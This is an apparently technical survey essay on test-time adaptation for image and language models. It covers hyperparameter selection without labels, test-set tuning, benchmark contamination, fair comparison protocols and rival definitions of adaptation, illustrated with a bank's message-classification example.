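Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much the choice matters for image classifiers. They ran seven methods on five datasets, which ranged from artificially corrupted photographs to paintings, sketches and newly collected pictures. For most methods they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum (how far an update continues in the direction of earlier ones), and for two methods with extra settings they tried 16. They then looked at which combination a user would pick under different rules:

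- **Oracle:** the highest accuracy on the test set.
- **100 labels:** the highest accuracy on 100 random test images.
- **Source:** the highest accuracy on source images after adaptation.
- **Other dataset:** the settings that worked best on a different labelled benchmark.
- **Consistency:** the most similar predictions for an image and altered copies of it.
- **Density:** the tightest groups of target images in the network's internal representation.
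- **Entropy:** the most confident predictions.

Only the last three rules need nothing beyond the model and the target inputs. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets, in percent. The unadapted model averages 44.2%.

| Method | Oracle | 100 labels | Source | Other dataset | Consistency | Density | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 51.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
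| EATA | 50.9 | 49.5 | 47.3 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 13.5 |
| SAR | 49.0 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 26.0 |
| MEMO | 48.9 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.7 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| RMT, without source data | 48.9 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| Tent | 48.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 16.4 |

The seventh method, LAME, changes only the model's outputs and has no learning rate to choose. It never beat the unadapted model.

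The averages hide some larger differences. On the corrupted photographs of CIFAR100-C, Tent scores 60.2% with oracle selection, 59.2% with 100 labels and 5.3% when the settings are chosen by lowest entropy. The unadapted model scores 53.6%. Tent minimises entropy, so this rule favours the run that lowered it most, even if that run gives nearly every image the same label. AdaContrast, which trains partly for consistency, fails in much the same way when its settings are chosen by consistency.

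Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend a rule that the method does not itself optimise, such as consistency for Tent. Such pairings usually scored within a few points of the oracle. But they identified the pairings that work from labelled test results, so a user who follows the advice indirectly uses a little information from those labels. The advice also failed when they repeated the test stream ten times. AdaContrast with the density rule then scored 7.4% on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, compared with 36.8% for the oracle.

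The choice of rule also changes which method looks better. EATA ranks second and Tent sixth under oracle selection, but Tent beats EATA under four of the five rules that use no test labels. Oracle selection can favour a method with more settings, because more settings give researchers more chances to find a good combination.

Tent's 5.3% comes from batches of ten images. With batches of 128, entropy selection gave Tent 66.1% on the same dataset, close to the oracle's 67.6%. Tent therefore does not always collapse, but a user without labels would not know whether it had.

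Choosing runs with 100 labels came within one point of the oracle in 20 of the 30 combinations of method and dataset, and the largest gap was 3.7 points. So few labels work well because they mainly serve to reject collapsed runs, and a model that is right 5% of the time is very unlikely to look like one that is right 60% of the time, even on 100 images. Telling 60% from 59% would take far more labels, but a mistake there loses only one point of accuracy.

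### How much of the best score is luck?

Oracle selection also inflates a score when all the settings are equally good. Suppose someone tries 16 settings, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and scores each on $n$ items. If their errors are independent, the best score exceeds the true accuracy by about

$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{n}}$$

on average, where 1.77 is the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution. With 100 items this is 8.7 points, so the researcher would report about 69% for a method whose accuracy is 60%. With 10,000 items it is 0.9 points. Real settings share a base model and test items, so their errors overlap and the effect is usually smaller.

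Luck can therefore explain very little of the gap on CIFAR100-C, which has 10,000 photographs in each of fifteen corrupted forms. The oracle's settings there really are better, but a user without labels can't find them. Luck is a much bigger concern on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. At 40% accuracy, the formula gives about 16 points if the model answers each problem once, although averaging over several sampled answers reduces this.

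Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this tuning inflates test accuracy. On three language tasks, they fine-tuned eight small pretrained models with 30 random hyperparameter settings each. They compared the setting that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set, and repeated the experiment 30 times with new data splits. Choosing on the test set added between 0.2 and 2.8 points to a model's average accuracy.

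Treating every model the same way hardly changed the ranking. On two of the three tasks, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places, and the models in each pair were practically tied. When one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, the favoured model overtook a rival in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task.

This looks milder than the results of Cygert and colleagues, but the two studies make different comparisons. Fregonara and colleagues compare two sets of labels from the same distribution. Cygert and colleagues compare having target labels with having none, and most definitions of test-time adaptation describe the case with none. Tuning every method on the test set may preserve a ranking among tuned methods without showing much about which one a bank should use when it has no labels.

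### The same problem in language models

Nobody seems to have published an equally broad test for language models that compares several adaptation methods, label-free selection rules and an oracle, though the problem is familiar. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) pointed out that researchers who claimed to teach a model from a few examples had often chosen the prompt or other settings using large labelled held-out sets. Prompts selected using only the few examples were only slightly better than random ones. One leading method's performance fell by 2–10% across eight tasks.

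More recent work on label-free reinforcement learning shows how much the stopping point can matter. In one experiment in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a second model scored the reasoning of a small Qwen model, and training used no correct answers. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by step 20, then fell to zero by about step 40. Someone who picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy would report a two-point gain from a run that would count as a total failure under a fixed 40-step schedule.

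Other settings also affect when training collapses. He and colleagues trained on majority answers to about 17,000 problems and varied one setting at a time. Training collapsed within 20 steps when they split each batch into updates on single items, and was most stable with one update per batch. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per question and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted the whole pass with eight or fewer. When they trained on subsets of the problems for 600 steps each, runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but runs on 512 or more did not.

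A user could learn some of this in advance from other people's experiments, as with the "other dataset" rule. But Lin and colleagues warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another, so their method needs tuning for each. Zuo and colleagues set the number of training passes in TTRL by the size of the dataset, which requires no labels. They also sampled answers at a temperature (the degree of randomness) of 1.0 for some models and 0.6 for others. They could have chosen these temperatures by a label-free rule or by benchmark scores, and the result would depend on test labels only if they used benchmark scores.

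Some researchers use a stronger model as a judge in place of human labels. The bank could have the judge assign provisional labels to its 2,000 messages, then keep the prompt whose labels match the judge's most often. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that relying on a judge alone can select the wrong settings, with no control over how often. It develops a way to combine many items judged by a model with a few labelled by people.

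### Sixty-four labels spent two ways

A bank with some labels must decide whether to train on them or use them to choose settings. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways of using labels for 64 people from the target state. They used either all 64 to validate a network trained only on source data, or 32 for validation and 32 for further training.

They averaged the results over the 500 pairs of states with the strongest conditional shift for each question. Splitting the labels did significantly better on the questions about addresses and public health insurance, and only marginally better on income. On the first two questions, a second batch of 32 labels evidently helped more as training data than as additional data for choosing settings.

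This comparison gives both sides the same labels, but Zeng and colleagues' main comparison does not. In that one, they used 32 target labels to choose the "unadapted" network's learning rate, size and number of training passes. They used the same 32 to choose the adapted network's settings, then another 32 to train it. They call this way of choosing settings "near-oracle". The 5.4-point gain on insurance is therefore the effect of going from 32 target labels to 64, and it does not show how either network would do with none.

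The validation set also had equal numbers of people with each answer, and assembling such a set requires knowing the answers. If 30% of people have the rarer answer, a researcher would have to label about 53 people on average to find 16 with that answer. Building the set can therefore take more labels than the method uses.

With only 32 validation labels, Zeng and colleagues may have chosen a mediocre setting. The noise in such a small validation set does not inflate their final scores, though, because they tested on 20,000 other people from the target state.

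### When the model answers and when it forgets

Two teams can use the same settings and still get different scores if one model answers each batch before updating on it and the other answers afterwards. Tent and *SLM-TTA* (2025), a method for models that respond to speech, differ in this way, though neither uses labels. Tent, by default, answers a batch and then updates on it. *SLM-TTA* updates on the batch first, answers it with the new weights, and then restores the original ones.

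Whether the model answers or updates first matters most when there are few batches. Suppose the bank's model is right 60% of the time before adaptation and 70% after its first update, with no further change. If it answers first and processes the 2,000 messages in five batches, it is right on 60% of the first batch and 68% of all messages. With 100 batches, overall accuracy is 69.9%. Updating first would give 70% in both cases, but a customer in the first batch would have to wait for the update.

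Repeated passes through the stream can help or seriously harm performance. With settings taken from another dataset, Tent scored 59.6% on CIFAR100-C after one pass. When Cygert and colleagues chose settings the same way but ran ten passes, it scored 28.7%. With ten passes, the oracle's settings still gave 60.4%, so good settings existed but were harder to find.

Resetting the model prevents damage from building up. MEMO, which adapts to altered copies of one image and then restores the original weights, was the only method that did well under every selection rule, but it took 22,474 seconds on CIFAR100-C, compared with 481 for Tent. Resetting less often takes less time, but someone has to decide when to reset. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tuned its method on 5% of one held-out dataset, citing the lack of a validation set in this setting. It then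 kept the same settings on every benchmark, which is much stricter than retuning for each one.

The order of the items also matters, at least for methods that carry something over from one item to the next. If all the bank's complaints arrive on a Monday, the model may learn to label every message that day a complaint. Cygert and colleagues found that the gap between the oracle and some label-free rules, especially consistency, widened when images of the same class arrived together. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) kept the stream order and the rest of the pipeline the same for a range of methods that adapt image-and-text models, and found that recent methods improved accuracy only marginally.

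### Test answers in the training data

A base model's training data may include the test answers, because developers train on web text that can contain benchmark questions and their solutions. Adaptation could then raise the score by making the model more likely to reproduce those answers. Target labels would affect the score through the base model's weights, even though the adaptation procedure uses no labels.

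*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews a dispute over "spurious rewards" that centres on this possibility. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, so most of the improvement did not require the rewards to carry any information about the answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same training.

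One explanation is that Qwen had memorized the benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the reward experiment on newly generated calculation problems, which no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random and incorrect ones produced at best small, unstable gains.

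Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one update may change the probability of an answer. They argue that clipping can strengthen the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, even when the rewards are random. A third group replies that this effect is too small to matter and that random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family. This group attributes the gains to the strength of the base model.

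*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) complicates the case for memory because it found considerable gains on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. It rewarded answers only for their format and length, in a set-up where clipping had no effect. However, unlike random rewards, these rewards can teach a model to finish its answer in the form that the scoring program expects, which helps on any benchmark.

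The papers disagree about which benchmarks are contaminated. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* counts MinervaMath as uncontaminated, but *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) uses it as one of two main cases for studying contamination, because random rewards changed scores on it so much. The same paper also found the memorisation pattern in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

Memorisation probably explains part of the gain in some label-free results, but not in all of them. The best-known TTRL figures come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, where contamination is a concern. But Zuo and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, compared with a gain of 36.7 points for the Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B shows little sign of having memorised the problems. The bank's messages are private, so it would not see any part of a gain that came from recalling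 a public benchmark.

As inexpensive precautions, Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one family of models, adding benchmarks newer than the model, and repeating the same training with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. The two repeat runs show how much improvement remains when the rewards don't depend on correctness. These precautions are badly needed because 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model.

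### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of target labels and counts all of them, including any used to choose a prompt, learning rate or checkpoint. *TGRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, states such a rule for its own method, which excludes retuning for individual benchmarks, choosing checkpoints by test score, sampling extra answers during training and using special settings during testing.

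Oracle results are still useful if researchers present them as an upper limit. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) uses one to calculate what share of the possible improvement a selection rule captures, which was 4.5% in one case. For its own rule, which has two settings, it divides the data into five parts and scores each part with settings chosen on the other four. This removes the inflation from luck, because no item helps choose the settings used to score it. The procedure still needs labelled target data, so the result is a fair score for a method that uses labels.

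Each method should also receive the same target inputs, in the same order and for the same number of passes, and should make its predictions at the same point relative to its updates. Where methods differ by design, as Tent and MEMO do, researchers should state the difference when they report results. They should take the same care with altered copies of images. Cygert and colleagues point out that some methods train on blurred or noisy copies that resemble the benchmark's corruptions, which gives those methods a hint about the shift.

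Compute is the easiest of these to overlook. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), one method that tunes a text prompt for each image gained about four points when it took 20 steps instead of one, but its running time rose from 1,546 to 23,943 seconds. The longer run would look better in a comparison that ignored time. The unadapted model should get the same amount of compute, which could be used to generate several answers and take a vote.

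Researchers can also make the score depend on how long a method takes. Under one existing protocol, data arrive at a fixed rate, and a method that is still processing one batch when the next arrives misses the new one. *Tempora* (2026) objects that this penalty rises in steps. If a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, methods that take 101 and 199 milliseconds per batch both miss half of the batches. The paper proposes measures based on actual time instead.

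The bank could start a fair trial by giving every method the same 32 filed messages, with no limit on how they are used. It could put them all in the prompt for many-shot prompting, use them to choose the learning rate for an entropy method, and use them to choose the wording of the instructions for the unadapted model. Each method would also get the same 2,000 unfiled messages and the same computing time. The bank would then score the methods on further messages, which a clerk would file only after the bank had fixed every setting.

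## Which methods count as adaptation under which definition?

The bank could learn from a fair trial which method to use, but not whether to call that method test-time adaptation. Several recent papers have proposed a common vocabulary for the field, but their proposals also conflict, mainly because each paper classifies methods by a different property.

### A state that changes and stays in use

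Niu and colleagues start from the parts of a deployed system that a procedure can overwrite. They call these its writable state, $\phi$. Test-time learning, in their definition, is any update

$$\phi^{+}=\mathrm{Update}(\phi;\,\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{te}},\,\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{te}})$$

whose result the system then uses while it is still in service. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{te}}$ is the set of target inputs, and $\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{te}}$ is feedback from outside, such as a user's correction or a tool's output, which may be empty. The state can be the weights, but also a prompt, a store of past cases or the input itself. The update can be a gradient step, a fixed formula or a new entry in a store. Test-time adaptation is the part of test-time learning that deals with distribution shift.

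This definition allows target labels because people can supply the feedback. If a clerk moves a misfiled message and the system stores the correction to use on later messages, that is test-time learning. It is also adaptation, because the bank's messages differ from the retailers'. Tent's definition would exclude it.

If adaptation is defined by its purpose, the term describes a use of TLM, which trains a model on its own prompts, rather than TLM itself. The survey lists TLM as a form of test-time training for distribution shift, as a way to fit a model to one user's language, and as a way to specialise a general model for a task. This overlap is deliberate, since Niu and colleagues say that a method may appear under several headings. Running the same program on a fresh batch of retailers' messages would be test-time learning but not adaptation.

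The survey also excludes improvements that reach users only through a separate, later training run. If the bank saves its messages for six months and the software company trains next year's model on them, that is ordinary training. An overnight run over the bank's messages seems to qualify as offline adaptation if it updates the system already in use.

*Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) instead distinguishes methods that spend more computation on an answer, methods that update the weights, and methods that leave the weights unchanged but store what the system has learned in a database and add it to each prompt. Niu and colleagues would count the database as writable memory, and therefore the third kind of method as test-time learning.

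*Sensi* also shows that an agent can learn in this sense without improving its performance. The agent plays puzzle games without being given the rules. Its first version solved two levels. The second worked through a list of things to learn, with a language model judging when it had learned each one, and finished the list in about 32 actions without solving a level. It had misread the changes between screens and stored false rules as facts. The second version still met the formal definition, which requires only that the agent's state change and that the agent use the new state.

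### Temporary and lasting changes

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) describes 48 techniques by six properties: what changes, why, what data the change needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects and what kind of model it is. The paper is concerned with regulation, where anyone who has to document a change to a model needs terms to describe it. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify some changes to a model in advance, and the EU's AI Act attaches duties to a "substantial modification" without defining fine-tuning in technical terms.

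In this taxonomy, test-time adaptation means updating a model's weights on unlabelled inputs it receives during use, to correct for the effects of a distribution shift, and then undoing the update. Using worked examples in a prompt, retrieved documents or extra search each has its own entry, as does fine-tuning on tens or hundreds of labels, which changes the weights permanently.

The rollback fits the standard version of test-time training, which resets the model after every image, but not Tent when it carries its updated weights from one batch to the next. A bank that ran Tent for months without a reset would have what the taxonomy calls an unbounded cumulative change, a category it normally uses for other techniques. Afdideh and colleagues allow for this, since they treat their entries as typical cases and want users to classify a deployment by what it does. The properties are therefore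 still useful when a method's name doesn't determine its category. The safety checks also differ, because someone has to verify that a reset restores the original weights, whereas an accumulating change needs continued monitoring.

Many-shot prompting also fits the categories poorly. The taxonomy describes in-context demonstrations as one to five examples, but Upasani and colleagues used as many as 5,390.

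Afdideh and colleagues advise documenting how long a change lasts in the model separately from how long it lasts in the system, which is easy to do. The bank's prompt is discarded after each request, but the file of 32 messages used in it stays on a server, and editing that file changes the answers.

### Changing the input instead of the model

Xiao and Snoek keep the rule against using target labels but widen the list of things a method may change. In their survey's five categories, a method may update the weights by gradient descent, produce new weights with a second network in a single pass, re-estimate the normalisation statistics, alter the input, or alter the prompt. They widen the list partly because updating the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

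For a changed input, they write

$$x'=\psi(x_t),\qquad y=f_{\theta_s}(x'),$$

where $\psi$ is the program that rewrites the target input $x_t$ and $f_{\theta_s}$ is the unchanged source model. For a changed prompt, they write $p_t=g(x_t,p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the original prompt and $g$ must work without labels. Many-shot prompting fails that condition. A prompt that a program composes from the bank's unfiled messages would pass.

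The survey's examples are looser than the formula. Some methods listed under prompts use a language model to describe each category and add the descriptions to the prompt. Such a prompt can depend on the category names without using any target input.

Input rewriting began with images. DDA, a method that both surveys describe, adds noise to a corrupted photograph and then removes it with an image generator trained on source photographs, using the corrupted original as a guide. The classifier doesn't change. A similar method at the bank might turn "wanna stop the DD thing" into "I would like to cancel a direct debit". It would rewrite each message on its own, so batch size and message order don't matter. But this kind of rewriting needs source data at some stage, because the generator has to learn what source data look like.

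Rewriting can also fail in a predictable way, because it moves an input towards the source domain, where the model gives the source domain's answer. Suppose the rewriting program learned from the retailers' messages and turns "I want to cancel my order" into "I want to cancel my purchase". The model will now file the message under cancellations with more confidence, which is wrong at the bank. The source domain's answer is also right for the target under covariate shift, as long as the rewriting preserves the meaning, but it may be wrong under conditional shift.

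Even with images, changing the input is not always enough. Niu and colleagues describe a later method, SDA, whose developers found that restored images were still a poor match for the classifier. They fine-tuned the classifier on synthetic images made in a similar way, so SDA changes the model before deployment. Lens, by contrast, changes the camera's sensor settings before it takes the picture. The survey classifies Lens as input adaptation, even though it changes neither the model nor an existing input.

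### Eleven methods under five definitions

The table applies five definitions to methods from the earlier sections. It assumes that the bank's messages differ from the retailers' and that the query's label stays hidden. "Undecided" means that the definition's wording supports both answers or doesn't address the case. Retrieved-neighbour training is brief training on stored passages that resemble the query. The outside adapter is a small scorer trained on the bank's labels. Ordinary fine-tuning ends before the bank deploys the model.

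| Method | Tent | Liang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Upasani and colleagues | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Input-perplexity training | yes | yes | undecided | no | yes |
| Majority-vote training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Retrieved-neighbour training | no | undecided | no | no | yes |
| Training on demonstrations | no | no | no | no | undecided |
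| Many-shot prompting | no | no | no | yes | undecided |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | no | undecided | no | yes | no |
| Voting without an update | no | undecided | no | undecided | no |
| Rewriting the input | undecided | yes | no | undecided | yes |
| Outside adapter trained on labels | no | no | no | undecided | undecided |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 32 labels | no | no | no | no | no |

Ordinary fine-tuning is the only method with the same status under all five definitions. No method that clearly counts as adaptation under Tent's definition counts under that of Upasani and colleagues, or vice versa, so papers that follow different ones of these two definitions may have no method in common.

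Several of the undecided cells need explaining. Hu and colleagues use different names for input-perplexity training and test-time adaptation, but allow both the same access. Liang and colleagues' formal definitions specify unlabelled target data but leave open whether a method may also consult an outside collection of text. These definitions let a method alter the model or its input, but voting alters neither. A model that rewrote its own inputs would meet Tent's limits on access but would have no label-free loss to minimise. If a separate generator rewrote the inputs, the method would not count as adaptation under Tent's definition.

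Upasani and colleagues describe adaptation as a change in behaviour without a change in weights, but use "test-time update" for changes made through the prompt. A vote and an outside adapter may therefore count as adaptation but not as test-time updates.

The definition from Niu and colleagues refers to feedback that the system receives at test time. Labels that a clerk provides while the system is in use clearly qualify, but it is unclear whether 32 labels from last month do. The same training run could therefore count as adaptation or not, depending on when the clerk provided the labels.

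Training on demonstrations has no clear "yes" in any column, although Akyürek and colleagues call it test-time training. *Agentic-TTT* also uses that name for it, for TLM, and for TTRL, the majority-vote method. The paper turns five such methods into tools and trains a model to choose among them for each question. Training on demonstrations can work from one question if it comes with examples, while TTRL needs a pool of questions from the same domain.

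Their effects differ just as much. Using TLM on every question left Qwen2.5-7B's score unchanged in six of eight task groups, but raised it from 10% to 87% on questions about long documents. TTRL did not change the long-document score but raised the score on logic games from 37% to 60%. The model that had learned to choose a method scored 51.0% overall, compared with 25.6% without adaptation. These gains are larger than an ordinary user should expect, because the researchers chose test questions on which some form of test-time training had helped in screening. Still, the label "test-time training" gives little indication of what a method needs or where it will work.

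### Can a definition leave out the cache and keep the input?

When a language model reads a prompt, it computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in the attention cache to use when processing later tokens. The cache changes with every token, comes from the target input, and affects the answer. Counting such changes as test-time learning would make every reply from a language model an example of it, so Niu and colleagues exclude states that change during normal inference, unless the system explicitly optimises them, writes them to memory or otherwise updates them with feedback.

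This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the survey's treatment of inputs. Some of the input methods it covers split an image into frequencies and replace the strength of those frequencies with values from the source domain. This is a fixed calculation that doesn't assess any answer, and the system uses the altered image for one prediction. The cache is also the result of a fixed calculation on the input, and neither feedback nor later use distinguishes the two cases.

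Layers that learn while they read are harder still. The survey counts one such design, TTT-Layer, as test-time learning. In place of an ordinary cache, the layer keeps a small model $W$, which can be a matrix, and updates it by one gradient step for each token $x_t$:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla_W\ell(x_t;W_{t-1}).$$

Let $k_t$ and $v_t$ be the token's key and value, and take the very simple loss $\ell=-v_t^{\top}Wk_t$, which falls as $Wk_t$ points more strongly in the direction of $v_t$. Its gradient is $-v_tk_t^{\top}$. Starting from $W_0=0$, the updates add up to

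$$W_t=\eta\sum_{i\le t}v_ik_i^{\top},\qquad\text{so}\qquad W_tq=\eta\sum_{i\le t}v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q)$$

when a later token looks something up with a vector $q$. The result is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches $q$. That is attention in its simplest form, without the normalisation that most language models add. TTT-Layer itself uses a reconstruction loss, and an ordinary cache keeps every key and value separately, so the two are not the same in practice. But in this simple case, one calculation is both gradient descent and attention, and the mathematics can't say which of them it "really" is.

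The boundary works if it is drawn by comparing the system with and without adaptation. The bank would first state what the system does with adaptation switched off, then count whatever the adaptation procedure adds. Rewriting a message would count as adaptation, but building a cache would not, because the unadapted model also builds one when it reads a message. Niu and colleagues come close to this when they refer to a "designated writable state" and a "standard inference procedure", but readers can apply the test only if researchers say what the standard procedure is. If a company built the frequency correction into its product before selling it, the correction would count as ordinary inference instead of adaptation, even though the product's answers would be the same.

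### Many-shot prompting

Upasani and colleagues say that in many-shot prompting, worked examples influence the answer through their keys and values in the context, a mechanism that Niu and colleagues leave out. Upasani and colleagues call this an update because it behaves like one, levelling off and sometimes going too far. On Banking77, the larger of their two Llama models lost accuracy with the longest prompt, which they interpret as too strong an update. When they used worked reasoning as examples for difficult science questions, accuracy rose up to four examples, then levelled off and fell.

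The resemblance is weak evidence at best, because a long prompt can also distract a model when it contains nothing worth learning. The example of the two banks with identical messages is a better reason to count many-shot prompting as adaptation. If each bank's filed messages make the same model follow that bank's practice, it is hard to deny that the system has adapted.

The real objection is that the method uses labels, not that its weights stay fixed. "Adaptation with target labels" seems the right description, as long as the examples come from the target domain.

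Under Niu and colleagues' definition, whether a prompt counts as adaptation also depends on whether it changes during use. If the bank writes the prompt once and never changes it, it looks like fixed context, which they exclude in the case of retrieval. A prompt that gains an example whenever a clerk corrects a mistake clearly meets the definition.

### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the prompt. Niu and colleagues count it as a way to spend more computation on an answer only when the system decides for itself when to search or lets its reasoning and its searches guide each other. Upasani and colleagues describe a prompt-based update as putting task-relevant information into the context, which covers retrieval of any kind. Their description seems too broad, because it also covers a prompt that states today's exchange rates.

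Whether the collection changes during use is a better guide. If the bank replaces the retailers' help pages with its own before it starts using the system, and the pages then stay the same, the adaptation happened before use and each later search is ordinary operation. If the system instead adds each day's messages and replies to the collection, target data are changing a store that later answers depend on. Niu and colleagues count a similar method for image classifiers, AdaNPC, as test-time learning. AdaNPC stores the features of each test image with the predicted label and classifies later images by a vote among their nearest neighbours in the store.

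This test covers only timing, so it doesn't show whether a collection contains labels. A fixed collection may contain thousands of filed messages from the target bank, and one that grows every day may have no correct headings.

### Voting

Voting without an update is the hardest of the three methods to count as adaptation, because it leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. If the model files "I want to cancel my order" under cancellations in 45% of its attempts and under payments in 35%, taking more votes only makes cancellations more likely to win. An extra example in the prompt can change those percentages, and so can the gradient step that majority-vote training adds.

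A vote over reworded messages is different because rewording changes the input, which can change the answer. Suppose that two rewordings give cancellations 30% and 35%, and payments 50% and 45%. Averaged over all three versions of the message, cancellations gets 36.7% and payments 43.3%, so the answer changes to payments. The combined method should therefore count as adaptation wherever rewriting the input does.

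The surveys are inconsistent here. Niu and colleagues class voting as extra computation, but they list LAME, which alters only a model's output probabilities, as a form of test-time adaptation. LAME gives similar items in a batch consistent labels, so the answer for one message can depend on the other messages in the batch. That is a fair reason to treat LAME differently from a vote on a single message, but it doesn't satisfy the definition, which requires a change to writable state and doesn't include outputs among the states it lists. Xiao and Snoek list a method called ZERO under prompt adaptation, although it combines the predictions for altered copies of an image, which doesn't change a prompt.

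### A statement of access

Researchers could avoid most of these arguments by stating what their method may see and change, whatever they call the method. The statement below answers the six access questions from the beginning, and adds how long the change lasts and what the system does without the change. It describes two ways the bank could adapt its model, by training it to predict the text of the unfiled messages or by putting filed messages in the prompt.

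| | Training on message text | Many-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | the model reads one message and picks one of five headings | the same |
| What changes | a low-rank correction to the weights (LoRA) | the prompt |
| How long it lasts | until the bank resets the model | the prompt for one request, the file of examples until someone edits it |
| Source data | none | none |
| Target inputs | 2,000 messages, once each, in order of arrival | the current message and 32 filed ones |
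| Order of steps | answers 100 messages, then trains on them | answers each message with the same examples |
| Target labels | none | 32, of which 24 go in the prompt and 8 test its wording |
| Choice of settings | values that worked on another labelled dataset | best score on the 8 labels |
| Access to the model | weights and gradients | text in, text out |
| Special source training | none | none |
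| Outside knowledge | the list of headings | the list of headings |
| Extra computation | 20 training steps | 24 more messages to read for every answer |

A paper with less room could write a column as a sentence: "We update a LoRA correction online on 2,000 target messages, answering each batch before training on it, using no source data or target labels, and taking settings from another dataset."

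The table shows that the training method satisfies Tent's definition and the prompt doesn't, while the opposite is true under Upasani and colleagues' definition. The statement also shows changes to a method that its name wouldn't reveal. For example, if the bank used its 32 filed messages to choose the training method's learning rate, the entry for target labels would change from "none" to "32, to choose the learning rate".
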